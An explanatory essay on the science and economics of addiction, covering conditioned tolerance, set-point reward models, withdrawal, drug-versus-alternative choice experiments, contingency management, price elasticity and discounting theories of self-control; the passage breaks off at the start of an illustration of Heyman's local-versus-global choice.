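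Low dopamine alone seems a poor explanation for why people go to great lengths to get a drug, since rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine didn't pursue any reward. The explanation could still be right if the loss in addiction is much smaller and the drug is the one reward still strong enough to overcome it. In that case, addicted people should lose interest in other rewards generally, even when no drug cues are present. If sensitization is the cause, they should have bursts of desire when cues appear, and other rewards need not lose their appeal.

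### Tolerance can depend on the place

Some tolerance comes from changes in the cells that a drug acts on, and some from the body letting less of the drug reach them. The psychologist Shepard Siegel showed that learning also contributes. *Context-Specific Habituation* reports that rats given morphine repeatedly in one place became tolerant to its painkilling effect there, but showed much less tolerance when they received it somewhere new. Siegel also found that this tolerance could undergo extinction, the weakening of a learned response when its cue no longer predicts anything.

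An experiment with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shows the learned counter-response more directly. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes animals that received a daily alcohol injection after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to prepare for the alcohol before it arrived.

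If mood works the same way, a regular drinker who goes to her usual bar and orders water may feel worse than she did outside. This could help explain why familiar places remain risky long after withdrawal has ended, although sensitized "wanting" could also explain much of this.

If a person's tolerance depends partly on familiar cues, a dose they usually survive could kill them in an unfamiliar place. *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death* describes an experiment in which Siegel and colleagues gave opioid-tolerant rats a large dose. Rats that received it in a new environment quickly showed signs of overdose and some died, while the same dose had a much smaller effect in the usual environment. Siegel also interviewed ten people who had survived heroin overdoses, and seven described unusual circumstances. That fits the theory, but ten survivors are too few to show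 how large the risk is, and we would also need to know how often people use heroin in unusual circumstances without overdosing.

A better-known danger is returning to an old dose after a break, when tolerance of every kind has fallen. In interviews reported in *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure* (2022), about half the participants used less heroin after a period of abstinence than they had before it. Others used the same amount, some because they assumed their bodies could handle it. A person judging the risk of a dose may therefore rely on experience that no longer applies.

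### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin put the idea of a counter-response into a learning model. The body tries to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point, the level it treats as ideal. In their model, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to that point. For a single quantity, the simplest version is

reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|

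The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it closes a gap, and it is less rewarding when the gap is small. An agent that learns from this reward will also learn to keep its body stable, provided it discounts later rewards.

Keramati and colleagues applied this model to cocaine. They assume that cocaine quickly raises some internal quantity, probably related to the effects of dopamine, and that each dose also slightly raises the set point, which falls slowly during abstinence. For example, suppose the level is 0 without the drug and one dose raises it to 10, while repeated use raises the set point from 6 to 10 and then to 14.

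| Set point | Gap without the drug | Gap after one dose | Reward from the dose | Where the dose leaves the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 above the set point |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | At the set point |
| 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 4 below the set point |

When the set point reaches 10, the dose only makes the user feel normal. When it reaches 14, the user needs 14 to feel normal, so the same dose is no longer enough. But the reward from taking it has risen from 2 to 10, because the dose now closes a larger gap. Someone can therefore have a stronger reason to take a drug even though they feel worse on it than they used to.

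As the first row also shows, the model oddly treats any level above the set point as a problem, so it doesn't count a high as an extra benefit. Other set-point theories do. *The traps of adaptation* describes theories in which, when the set point is low, a small dose produces euphoria and abstinence has no effect. In both kinds of theory, a higher set point explains tolerance and withdrawal.

The model reproduces several results from rats. Rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day took a steady amount, while those with six hours increased their intake over days to a level 200% higher. In the model, the set point recovers during 23 hours without cocaine, but 18 hours is too short. When doses were larger, rats also took them less often, so their total intake changed little. They seem to have been regulating a level, much as Stein and Ray's rats kept their brain stimulation within a range.

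Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction. A rat used to large doses should wait until its level has fallen far enough to make room for another, so if the dose suddenly shrinks, the rat should be well short of the set point and press quickly to catch up. They cut the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg halfway through a two-hour session with 21 rats. The gaps between the first few doses after the cut were significantly shorter than later gaps, as the model predicted. Earlier models, in which the rat responds as soon as its level drops below the set point, predict no such burst.

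This is good evidence that rats regulate their cocaine intake, but it doesn't show that use moves the set point. So far, researchers can infer the set point only from how much cocaine the rats take, and that intake is what the set point is supposed to explain. In the model, cocaine also has no value to an animal without a deficit. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so nearly all of them would need a deficit before their first dose. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages could cause one.

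Experiments with punishment are especially relevant to the claim that drug use becomes compulsive. When each cocaine infusion came with a shock, rats used to long access and rats used to short access both quickly cut back. Once the shocks stopped, the long-access rats soon returned to their old rate, while the short-access rats were still taking less than their old rate after three more sessions. In the model, the long-access rats need the drug more, so they try the lever again sooner and find that the shocks have stopped. If that is right, they go back to taking the drug because of this need and what they have learned, and they are still as sensitive to punishment as before.

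### How the choice changes

Suppose the teacher now drinks every night. When she first started drinking wine, it made an ordinary evening more enjoyable. Now she needs it to have an ordinary evening, and without it she has a bad one. She enjoys the wine less than she did, but skipping it makes her feel worse than it used to, and it does so right away.

The net benefit of stopping comes later. Suppose drinking keeps a dependent drinker at her set point but does 7 units of harm a day to her work and health. If she stops, she avoids that harm but feels 10 units of discomfort on the first day, 9 on the second, and so on down to 6, where it stays.

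| Day | Cost of drinking | Cost of not drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 onwards | 7 | 6 |

Stopping leaves her worse off by 6 units in total over the first three days, then better off by 1 unit a day from the fifth day on, so she breaks even after ten days. If she considers only the next few days, she will keep drinking even if she predicts every number correctly. She could also make the same comparison every morning and put off stopping each time. Economists have built models in which past use accumulates and changes the value of further use in a similar way.

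Real withdrawal can last longer than in this example. Williams reports that symptoms typically peak within three days and improve by the fourth week. Lembke recommends 30 days of abstinence, partly so people can find out how they feel without the drug. This gets them past the period when, as in the example, stopping seems to be a mistake. But suddenly stopping without medical help can be dangerous for someone physically dependent on alcohol.

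The teacher's drinking can be explained without a signal that overrides her judgement, since the relief is real and she has a good reason to want it. Her nightly wine is also a less clear case of wireheading than her first glass was, because it now corrects a bodily problem, though one that her earlier drinking caused.

### Does withdrawal explain addiction?

Relapses long after detoxification are a problem for the view that people stay addicted mainly to avoid withdrawal. Koob and his colleagues can reply that low mood lasts much longer than the bodily symptoms, and studies of long-abstinent patients give this some support. But low mood wouldn't explain relapses that happen without distress. To test Koob's reply, researchers would need to follow people after they stop taking the drug and see whether their mood worsens before they relapse. *Dark Times* (2020) finds preliminary support for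 the idea that people use methamphetamine to relieve bad feelings, but mainly from studies that can't show how those feelings change over time.

Cocaine is highly addictive, but its addictiveness is harder to explain by withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that observed cocaine users for 28 days after they stopped taking high doses. Their symptoms were modest and fairly short-lived, and the researchers found no evidence of lasting changes in mood. Similarly, some people with alcohol use disorder drink heavily and still enjoy it at a stage when they have little withdrawal or low mood to relieve.

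Physical dependence doesn't reliably lead to addiction either. Marchette and colleagues accept that even drugs with no potential for addiction can cause dependence. Santiago-Martinez and colleagues give caffeine and antidepressants as examples of drugs that cause dependence without the compulsive seeking and craving found in addiction. Someone who stops an antidepressant abruptly may feel ill for weeks without trying hard to get more.

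Medical patients provide similar evidence about opioids. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. This figure is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these patients take opioids too briefly to become dependent. A better comparison would include only patients who had withdrawal symptoms when they stopped. Even *The dark side of emotion* (2015), which favours Koob's account, concludes that increased sensitivity to pain is unlikely by itself to cause addiction in the small share of vulnerable patients.

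Withdrawal is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction, but it can be the main reason a particular person doesn't stop. Marchette and colleagues cite research in which people with untreated opioid use disorder saw withdrawal as the deciding factor in continuing to use opioids and delaying treatment. According to Robinson and Berridge, opioid withdrawal can also make drug cues more attractive, so it may increase "wanting" as well as giving people something to escape. A medicine that eases withdrawal could make stopping much easier for these people, but they might still need other help to avoid starting again.

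## Do drug users respond to prices and alternatives?

People who feel ill or miserable without a drug have a stronger reason to take it, but other reasons might still outweigh it. Researchers have tested this by offering drug users money in place of a dose, raising the drug's price, and paying people to stay off it. Each usually reduces drug use. However, some of the best-known results are weaker than popular accounts suggest, and they show less about self-control than people often assume.

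### Cocaine or five dollars

*Applying Behavioral Economics to the Challenge of Reducing Cocaine Abuse* (Higgins, 1999) describes a 1994 experiment with four occasional cocaine users who weren't dependent on it. They could choose up to ten times between snorting 10 mg of cocaine and receiving money, which the researchers paid right after the session. All four had earlier chosen cocaine over a placebo every time. They chose cocaine less often as the money increased, and never when they could get $2 per choice. Someone who gave up the full 100 mg at that rate earned $20, which a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press mistakenly reports as "a mere $2 reward".

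*Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart et al., 2000) studied six experienced cocaine smokers, two men and four women, as hospital inpatients. In each of eight sessions, the participants sampled that day's dose (0, 12, 25 or 50 mg), then chose five times between the same dose and a $5 voucher. The voucher was for money in some sessions and merchandise in others. Participants chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the voucher was for money rather than merchandise.

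In a book extract published in WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013), the psychologist Carl Hart describes one participant, a street bookseller who smoked crack four or five times a week. About 15 minutes after his first hit, he calmly turned down another and took $5 instead. This is good evidence against the idea that one hit compels the next. But Hart later learned that the dose was low, and offering $5 can have very little effect when the dose is high. The Oxford University Press supplement describes a 2003 study in which regular crack smokers chose doses of 25 or 50 mg over a $5 merchandise voucher on almost every trial.

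Cash may have worked better than merchandise because people could spend it on anything, including cocaine. Hart's participants typically spent $100 to $500 a week on crack. Someone who takes $5 instead of a weak dose, and later puts the money towards a stronger one, has responded to a price without preferring anything else to cocaine.

Effort and alcohol also affect whether people choose cocaine. *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012) found that people chose cocaine less often when the alternative took less work to earn. Higgins describes a second experiment, in which seven occasional users drank alcohol or a placebo before choosing between cocaine and money. Alcohol made them choose cocaine more often, especially when the most money was on offer. On average, the amount of money still affected their choices after they drank alcohol, but for some individuals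 it no longer did.

### Did every user take the $20?

Tierney's *New York Times* article about Hart's work, *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*, reports that when Hart raised the cash alternative to $20, "every single addict, of meth and crack alike, chose the cash". They supposedly knew they would have to wait weeks for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Addiction* also reports that all the participants took the money when the amount increased.

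The published methamphetamine study, *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012), reports a weaker result. Its 13 participants were men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month on average, and only three met the criteria for dependence. On one day, each man snorted a dose of methamphetamine, d-amphetamine (a closely related prescription drug) or placebo, and received some money. The next day he had ten chances to choose between a tenth of that dose and a tenth of that money.

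The full amount was $5 for seven of the men, who chose the drug on 41% of occasions, and $20 for the other six, who chose it on 17%. The men offered $5 chose the larger dose of either drug about half the time, while those offered $20 chose the drugs no more often than placebo.

So the men offered $20 usually took the money, but not always. Hart's article, *As With Other Problems, Class Has a Role*, is closer to the data in saying that they "almost never" chose the drug, though it also calls the participants addicts. The claim that they waited several weeks is wrong for this study, because the men received their money or drug right after choosing. It may be right for the crack smokers, who according to Tierney collected their rewards when they left the hospital. But the crack study from 2000 offered only $5, so it can't support the claim about $20.

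The percentages are also hard to interpret because the men had to work harder each time they repeated a choice. The first choice of either option took 50 mouse clicks, the second choice of the same option took 100, and so on up to 2,800 for the tenth. Choosing the drug five times and money five times took 3,100 clicks, while choosing the same option every time took 11,550. A man who chose the drug half the time may therefore have been saving effort. The $20 result is more impressive for the same reason, because taking the money eight times out of ten required 6,500 clicks.

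Still, the two amounts went to different groups of six or seven men, so chance differences between the groups could have been large. The men also took the drug in the morning and then spent about four hours on computer tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that the men might have chosen differently in the evening, with other people around and less work to do.

None of the participants in these two studies was seeking treatment. Hart thought it would be unethical to give cocaine to someone who wanted to quit. The studies therefore show less about the people clinicians worry about most, and it is hard to say whether those people would choose the drug more or less often. People who want to quit have an extra reason to take the money, but many want help because they have already failed to stop.

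Some evidence suggests that addicted people are harder to tempt away from the drug. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) cites a laboratory study in which dependent cocaine users chose cocaine over money more often than long-term users who weren't addicted, whatever the amount of money. This fits the milder claim that addiction raises the incentive needed to change behaviour. The study doesn't show that addiction caused the difference, because people who value cocaine more may also be more likely to become addicted.

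### Why monkeys chose cocaine and rats chose sweet water

Researchers can give animals far more drug than they could give people, and can control what else the animals can choose. The results seem contradictory at first.

| Animals | Drug | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkeys with no other food (1978) | Cocaine | Food | Chose cocaine almost every time |
| Three hungry rhesus monkeys (1992) | Cocaine | Food | Chose cocaine when it was cheap and mostly food when it cost at least 16 times as much |
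| 184 rats (2010) | Cocaine | Saccharin solution | 16 preferred cocaine |
| Rats (2018) | Heroin or methamphetamine | Another rat's company | Chose company over 90% of the time |
| 32 rats (2022) | Alcohol | Another rat's company | 28 preferred alcohol |

The first experiment, by Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster, is probably the best evidence for the popular belief that cocaine is irresistible. Every 15 minutes, day and night, their monkeys could choose between an injection of cocaine and a little food. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012) reports that the monkeys lost 6–10% of their body weight over eight days. Cocaine suppresses appetite, so each dose may have made the next meal less attractive.

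Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux got the opposite result with rats. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between two levers, one for an injection of cocaine and one for 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats tried both levers each day before choosing. They began to prefer saccharin on the second day, and 94% ended up preferring it. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, didn't change their preference. Eleven other rats had taken cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, more than tripling their daily intake, and they soon preferred saccharin too.

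The monkeys and rats differ less than these results suggest, because both choose a reward less often when it takes more lever presses. In the 1992 experiment, which Higgins describes, food always took 30 presses. All three monkeys chose cocaine almost exclusively at moderate doses when it took 30 or 120 presses, but less than half the time when it took 480 or 960. The Bordeaux rats switched from saccharin to cocaine when Cantin and colleagues kept cocaine at two presses and raised the number for saccharin. The rats chose the two about equally when saccharin took roughly eight times as many presses as cocaine, and at 16 times as many, 10 of 11 had switched to cocaine. Several recent monkey studies required 100 presses for food and 10 for cocaine, so it isn't surprising that the monkeys often chose cocaine.

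Timing seems to matter at least as much. According to the Oxford University Press supplement, dopamine peaks about two seconds after a food reward but can take up to 60 seconds to peak after a cocaine injection. When Ahmed's group delivered both rewards without a delay, only about 20% of rats chose cocaine, but most did when the group delayed both rewards by 60 seconds. Lenoir and colleagues had delayed saccharin by up to 18 seconds without reversing the preference, but that delay may have been too short. The rats' original choice may therefore reflect how quickly each reward acts more than which reward is better.

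An experiment that offers only cocaine can easily make the drug look more valuable than it is. Cantin and colleagues offered 29 rats one reward at a time and raised the number of presses required until each rat gave up. The rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for saccharin, yet 24 of them preferred saccharin when they could choose. Cocaine is a stimulant, so doses taken close together had probably made the rats press more. With a ten-minute gap after each reward, another group worked about equally hard for both and still preferred saccharin.

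Some rats prefer cocaine even when they have a sweet alternative. The 16 that chose it over saccharin drank as much saccharin as the others when they sampled it, so they didn't dislike the taste. Three of them still chose cocaine when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar. In *HIV-1 proteins dysregulate motivational processes and dopamine circuitry*, rats that at first chose sucrose over cocaine by more than two to one reversed that ratio within seven days. According to the Oxford supplement, Ahmed's group also didn't use the training procedures that best produce compulsive cocaine use.

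### When the alternative is company

Marco Venniro led the 2018 experiment in the table, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Rats could press one lever for a drug infusion or another to open a door to a second rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), they opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after they had taken methamphetamine for many days and showed behaviour that resembled addiction. They chose company less consistently when it came after a delay or with a punishment.

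The company also seemed to affect later craving. Rats that had methamphetamine taken away pressed more for it after 15 and 45 days than on the first day, but rats that had given it up for company did not. If something similar happens in people, it may matter whether someone stops because they found something better to do or because they couldn't get the drug.

The result was very different with alcohol. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) offered 32 male rats either alcohol or time with a cagemate, and only two preferred the cagemate. Living alone for at least two weeks made other rats work harder for company, but they still chose alcohol about 96% of the time. Rats kept choosing alcohol even when it took 10 to 16 times as much work as company.

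The same laboratory had earlier found that only about 15% of rats chose alcohol over saccharin, whereas rats in the later study preferred alcohol to social contact. That preference might be specific to alcohol, but it might also depend on the strain of rat, since Venniro's group used a different one. Either way, it makes little sense to ask whether drugs are more rewarding than "natural" rewards without saying which drug, which reward and under what conditions.

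### Paying people to stay off drugs

Alternatives seem to work better at preventing drug use than at stopping it. Higgins describes an experiment in which groups of 12 rats had 30 days to start taking cocaine. All the rats with only water to drink became regular users, compared with 75% of those given a sweet drink during the experiment and 50% of those who had also had it for three weeks beforehand. In another experiment, a sweet drink reduced rats' cocaine intake much less when it was added after they had established a habit than when it was available from the start.

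Higgins suggests that an established habit may require a stricter arrangement, in which the user gets the alternative only by giving up the drug. Contingency management does this by rewarding people for drug-free tests. In one programme, cocaine-dependent adults gave urine samples three times a week and earned points for each sample that showed no cocaine, which they could exchange for goods. A comparison group got the same treatment but received slips of paper with no monetary value.

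By 1999 Higgins knew of 13 controlled trials of contingency management for cocaine, of which 11 found a significant reduction in use. He thought no other treatment for cocaine had comparable support. Later meta-analyses covering a wider range of drugs have generally found a moderate benefit during treatment, of about 0.4 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average patient who receives rewards does better than about 66% of those who don't. The benefit shrinks after the rewards stop, and reviews differ on how much of it remains after six months.

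These trials are better evidence about addiction than the laboratory studies, because the patients were dependent, wanted treatment and could buy drugs outside the clinic. Many of them abstained for rewards that were small compared with the harm addiction was doing them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that alternatives no longer matter. But many others kept using drugs despite the rewards, and the trials don't show whether larger rewards would have led them to abstain.

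The choice account and the hijacking account can both explain why the benefit of paying people to abstain fades after the payments end. On the choice account, people return to the drug because they are no longer rewarded for abstaining. On the incentive-sensitization theory, a version of the hijacking account, the payments may have outweighed the urge to take the drug without removing it. Patients who find a job or rebuild a friendship while abstinent may do better on either account, because they have a new reason to stay off the drug once the payments stop.

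### How much do people cut back when prices rise?

Economists measure the response to price by elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Typical estimates are about −0.4 for cigarettes in rich countries and about −0.5 for alcohol. Estimates for illegal drugs vary more, because nobody keeps sales records and purity differs from one purchase to the next, but most lie between 0 and −1.

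Suppose a smoker buys 20 packs a month at $10 each and has an elasticity of −0.4. If the price rises by 10%, she buys about 4% fewer. For larger changes, a better formula is

new quantity = old quantity × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

| Price per pack | Packs per month | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20.0 | $200 |
| $11 | 19.3 | $212 |
| $20 | 15.2 | $303 |

Doubling the price cuts her smoking by about a quarter, but she now spends about 50% more on cigarettes. Both changes matter for judging whether she is in control, because she has responded to the price but is also giving up more of everything else to smoke. The extra spending doesn't by itself show compulsion, since people also spend more on basic foods when prices rise.

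We can make a rough comparison with the methamphetamine study by treating the money each man gave up as the price of the drug. The men chose the drug 41% of the time in the group where each drug choice meant giving up 50 cents, and 17% of the time in the group where it meant giving up $2. This gives an elasticity of about −0.6, which is similar to the estimates for cigarettes and alcohol but very uncertain because of the small separate groups and the clicking requirement.

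An average elasticity can also hide large differences between people. If 100 smokers reduce their total consumption by 4% after a price rise, each may have cut back slightly, or four may have quit while the other 96 smoked as much as before. Estimates for heavy drinkers are often closer to zero than those for drinkers in general, which suggests that people do differ in this way. To find out whether addicted people respond to price, researchers need to follow individuals and see whose use changes.

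### What a response to price can show

Unlike a knee-jerk reflex, drug use can change in response to money, effort and company. The strongest version of the hijacking account, on which prices, effort and alternatives have no effect on drug use, is therefore false for most of the drug users and animals in these experiments. It might still be true of a small minority, such as the three hungry rats that ignored sugar, but even they might have switched if getting cocaine had taken enough effort.

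Drug users who choose an alternative to a drug have not necessarily weighed up their options and chosen freely. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, describe an earlier experiment in which thirsty rats learned to choose water over cocaine. The rats still preferred water after drinking their fill, which suggests that the preference had become a habit. An animal can therefore turn down a drug without considering what either option is worth to it at that moment.

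People who respond to a drug's price may still overvalue the drug. Redish's simulated agents bought less of the drug when its price rose, even though their learning signal had inflated its value. A finding that addicted people respond to price as strongly as other people could count against his model, but few of the experiments have compared the two groups.

Someone in opioid withdrawal can respond to alternatives and still be under severe pressure. Banks and Negus report that opioid-dependent animals in withdrawal chose opioids over food much more often than before, and that methadone reversed this. By contrast, neither heavy cocaine use nor stopping it significantly changed how often monkeys chose cocaine over food. A person in opioid withdrawal might still turn down heroin for a large enough sum. It would be odd to call their choice free for that reason, since many people who act under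 threat would also choose differently for enough money.

A person can also respond sensibly to the prices and alternatives she faces and still end up worse off. In most of these experiments, the money, the sweet water or the company came within seconds or hours of the choice. Many of the harms of drug use come much later. Banks and Negus note that punishment is less effective at deterring animals from taking cocaine when it is delayed. The teacher might skip her wine tonight for $20 in cash, but drink it despite a risk to her liver in 20 years, even though she would pay far more than $20 to avoid that risk.

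## How can a delayed cost lose to an immediate reward?

If people give delayed outcomes less weight, a large cost next week can lose to a smaller pleasure tonight. That is enough to explain why the teacher drinks, but not why she drinks after resolving not to, which requires a particular pattern of discounting. Several theories of addiction try to explain that pattern or to explain addiction without it. They disagree about whether drug users follow a consistent plan, and therefore about whether users could benefit from protection against their own choices.

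### Two ways to discount

Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which an outcome loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay:

V = A × γᴰ

Here V is the outcome's value now, A is the value it will have when it arrives, D is the delay in days, and γ is the fraction of value that remains after each extra day. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur proposed a hyperbola instead:

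V = A / (1 + kD)

Stein and colleagues (2022) note in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* that this formula generally describes people's choices well. With a discount rate of *k* per day, an outcome loses half its value after 1/*k* days, which is five days if *k* is 0.2. Value falls fastest at the start, so the first day of delay removes 17% of the value, while the eleventh removes only 6% of what is left.

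Suppose the teacher has a *k* of 0.2 and values an evening's drinking at 40. The drinking uses up time she needs to prepare for an inspection, which leads to a cost of 100 ten days later. On the evening, that cost counts as 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10), or 33.3, so she drinks. Ten days earlier, the drinking was ten days away and counted as 13.3, while the cost was 20 days away and counted as 20, so she resolved not to drink.

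| Days before the evening | Drinking (hyperbola) | Cost (hyperbola) | Drinking (exponential) | Cost (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 35.8 | 29.9 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 |

With the hyperbola, she changes her mind about 40 hours before the evening. The exponential columns use a γ of 0.896, which gives the same values on the evening, but in those columns the drinking is worth more than the cost all along. No other γ would make her change her mind either. At *t* days before the evening, the drinking is worth 40γᵗ and the cost 100γᵗ⁺¹⁰. The cost divided by the drinking is 2.5γ¹⁰, which doesn't depend on *t*, so whichever is larger on one day is larger on every day. An exponential discounter who drinks, however impatient she is, had always planned to.

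In this example, the teacher breaks her resolution even though no signal overrides her judgement, and she could do the same with cake or television. A broken resolution is therefore weak evidence of hijacking, and so is later regret.

Experiments cited by Stein and colleagues have found such reversals. Adding the same delay to both options made the larger, later reward more attractive than the smaller, sooner one. But the teacher example simplifies by using one *k* for both the pleasure and the cost. In their own study, the 302 smokers discounted monetary losses less steeply than gains. If the teacher's *k* for the cost were 0.1, the cost would count as 50 on the evening and she would stay sober.

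It is also unclear whether addicted people discount losses unusually steeply. Zhang, Kader and colleagues (2025) report in *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* that 100 women with opioid use disorder had lower discount rates for losses than 86 female students. But they also report that the women with the disorder avoided immediate losses more than the students, which would normally indicate a higher rate, so the result is hard to interpret.

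### Bargaining with later selves

A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how someone like the writer John Cheever makes plans in the morning and frustrates them by drinking in the afternoon. Ainslie treats the planner and the drinker as one person at different times, negotiating over partly conflicting interests. The planner can't simply give the drinker orders.

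Ainslie's solution is that people predict their future behaviour from what they do now. If the teacher drinks tonight despite her resolution, she has less reason to believe she will refuse next time, so more than one evening is at stake. Suppose the same choice comes up every ten days, and she expects to do each time whatever she does tonight. These are the totals from tonight's point of view:

| Evenings at stake | Total value of drinking | Total cost |
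|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 67.6 |

With three evenings at stake, she has reason to refuse tonight's drink, because the later evenings are far enough away for her to value them as she did when she made her resolution. Bundling choices in this way wouldn't help an exponential discounter, because the cost would be the same fraction of the pleasure on every evening.

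Bundling lets people control themselves without a separate faculty of willpower, but it is fragile. The teacher may decide that tonight is a special occasion and doesn't count. If she breaks her rule, she may stop expecting to keep it, which removes much of her reason to refuse the next drink. Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) presents a formal model of such rules in which a lapse damages people's confidence in their own willpower.

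*The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment at the University of Cape Town in which 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of real money. Each person faced four of these choices, two weeks apart. Some made each choice separately, some heard a suggestion to treat the four as a series, and some had to let their first choice stand for all four. Smokers chose the larger, later sum more often when the experimenters suggested or forced this bundling of choices, but non-smokers did not. Non-smokers might already think of the choices as a series, as the researchers had predicted. But the groups were small, since the 30 smokers were divided among three conditions.

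Stein and colleagues found that bundling also made smokers give more weight to delayed gains and especially to delayed losses, although the money was hypothetical. Increasing the number of outcomes from three to nine made no significant difference. *Do people bundle sequences of choices* reports strong support for bundling with real money, in an experiment designed to distinguish it from advance commitment. These results show that people choose more patiently when they see a choice as one of a series, but not that fear of setting a precedent keeps them from using drugs.

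### Addiction as a consistent plan

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took a different approach. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume exponential discounting and a person who plans ahead. Past use builds up a stock, which wears off over time:

change in stock = current use − wear-off rate × stock

For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off and makes a given amount of the drug less satisfying, but it also makes using more of the drug more valuable compared with using less. A rational user counts the future harm as part of the drug's price. In their model, using more now leads to more use later only if

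(discount rate + 2 × wear-off rate) × *a* > *b*

Here *a* is how much a larger stock increases the value of using a little more, and *b* is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction, but a patient person can become addicted if *a* is large enough.

The model can produce a tipping point. Suppose 20% of a drinker's stock wears off each week, and her best plan is to drink 0.3 × stock − 2 units a week. With a stock of 30, she drinks 7 units while 6 wear off, so the stock grows. With a stock of 10, she drinks 1 while 2 wear off, so it shrinks. The tipping point is a stock of 20. Becker and Murphy use tipping points to explain why most people smoke either a fair amount or not at all. A stressful period can also push someone past the tipping point, and heavy use then continues after the stress ends.

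Sudden quitting follows from the same logic. When an addiction is strong, a drink today is worth much more to someone who will also drink heavily tomorrow. Once she plans to stop, today's drink loses much of its value, so tapering off makes little sense. Becker and Murphy conclude that people end strong addictions only by stopping abruptly, and that weak will isn't needed to explain this.

Becker and Murphy also deny that their theory implies that addicted people are happy. They argue that people may start using a drug because of a divorce or a death, and be miserable, but would be even more miserable without it. They compare smokers who say that they want to quit but can't to single people who say that they want to marry but can't. In their view, both are waiting until the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. This interpretation is coherent, but it gives smokers no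 reason to make future smoking harder for themselves, because they expect that they will still agree with their present plan later.

### Adding a bias towards the present

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, keep the stock of past use but change the discounting. If U₀ is how well off the person is today and U₁ is how well off she will be in the next period, she maximises

U₀ + β(γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …)

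The extra factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all future rewards and costs. With a β of 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. With a β of 0.6 and a γ of 0.943 per day, the teacher's cost again counts as 33.3 on the evening, less than the 40 for drinking, so she drinks. Ten days earlier, the drinking counts as 13.3 and the cost as 18.5, so she intends to stay sober. She still intends to the day before, when they count as 22.6 and 31.4. Her preference reverses only when the evening arrives, whereas with Mazur's hyperbola it reverses almost two days earlier.

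Gruber and Köszegi distinguish between naive and sophisticated present-biased users. Naive users believe they will carry out their plans, so they may have one more cigarette, expecting to quit tomorrow. Sophisticated users know they will be tempted again and choose today with that in mind, so they may want to restrict their own future choices.

The two economic theories imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers follow a consistent plan, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are present-biased, it can also protect them from harm they would have planned to avoid. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to others. They calculate that even a modest present bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. They use the smoker's long-run preferences as the standard. That seems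 reasonable, since smokers would use the same preferences to vote on a tax that started tomorrow, but it is a moral judgement that the smoking data can't settle.

### One drink or a pattern of drinking

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, explains this without a discount curve. He imagines a host who keeps offering a guest brandy. Each time, another brandy seems better than none, so a guest who considers one drink at a time keeps accepting until he is too drunk to continue. If he considers the whole evening and its consequences, such as his family disowning him for coming home drunk again, he never accepts. Heyman calls the first way of judging local and the second global, and credits the theory to Richard Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec.

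The values below are invented for illustration. The more the teacher has been drinking lately, the less she enjoys a drink. She also enjoys sober evenings less, because she has neglected her friends.

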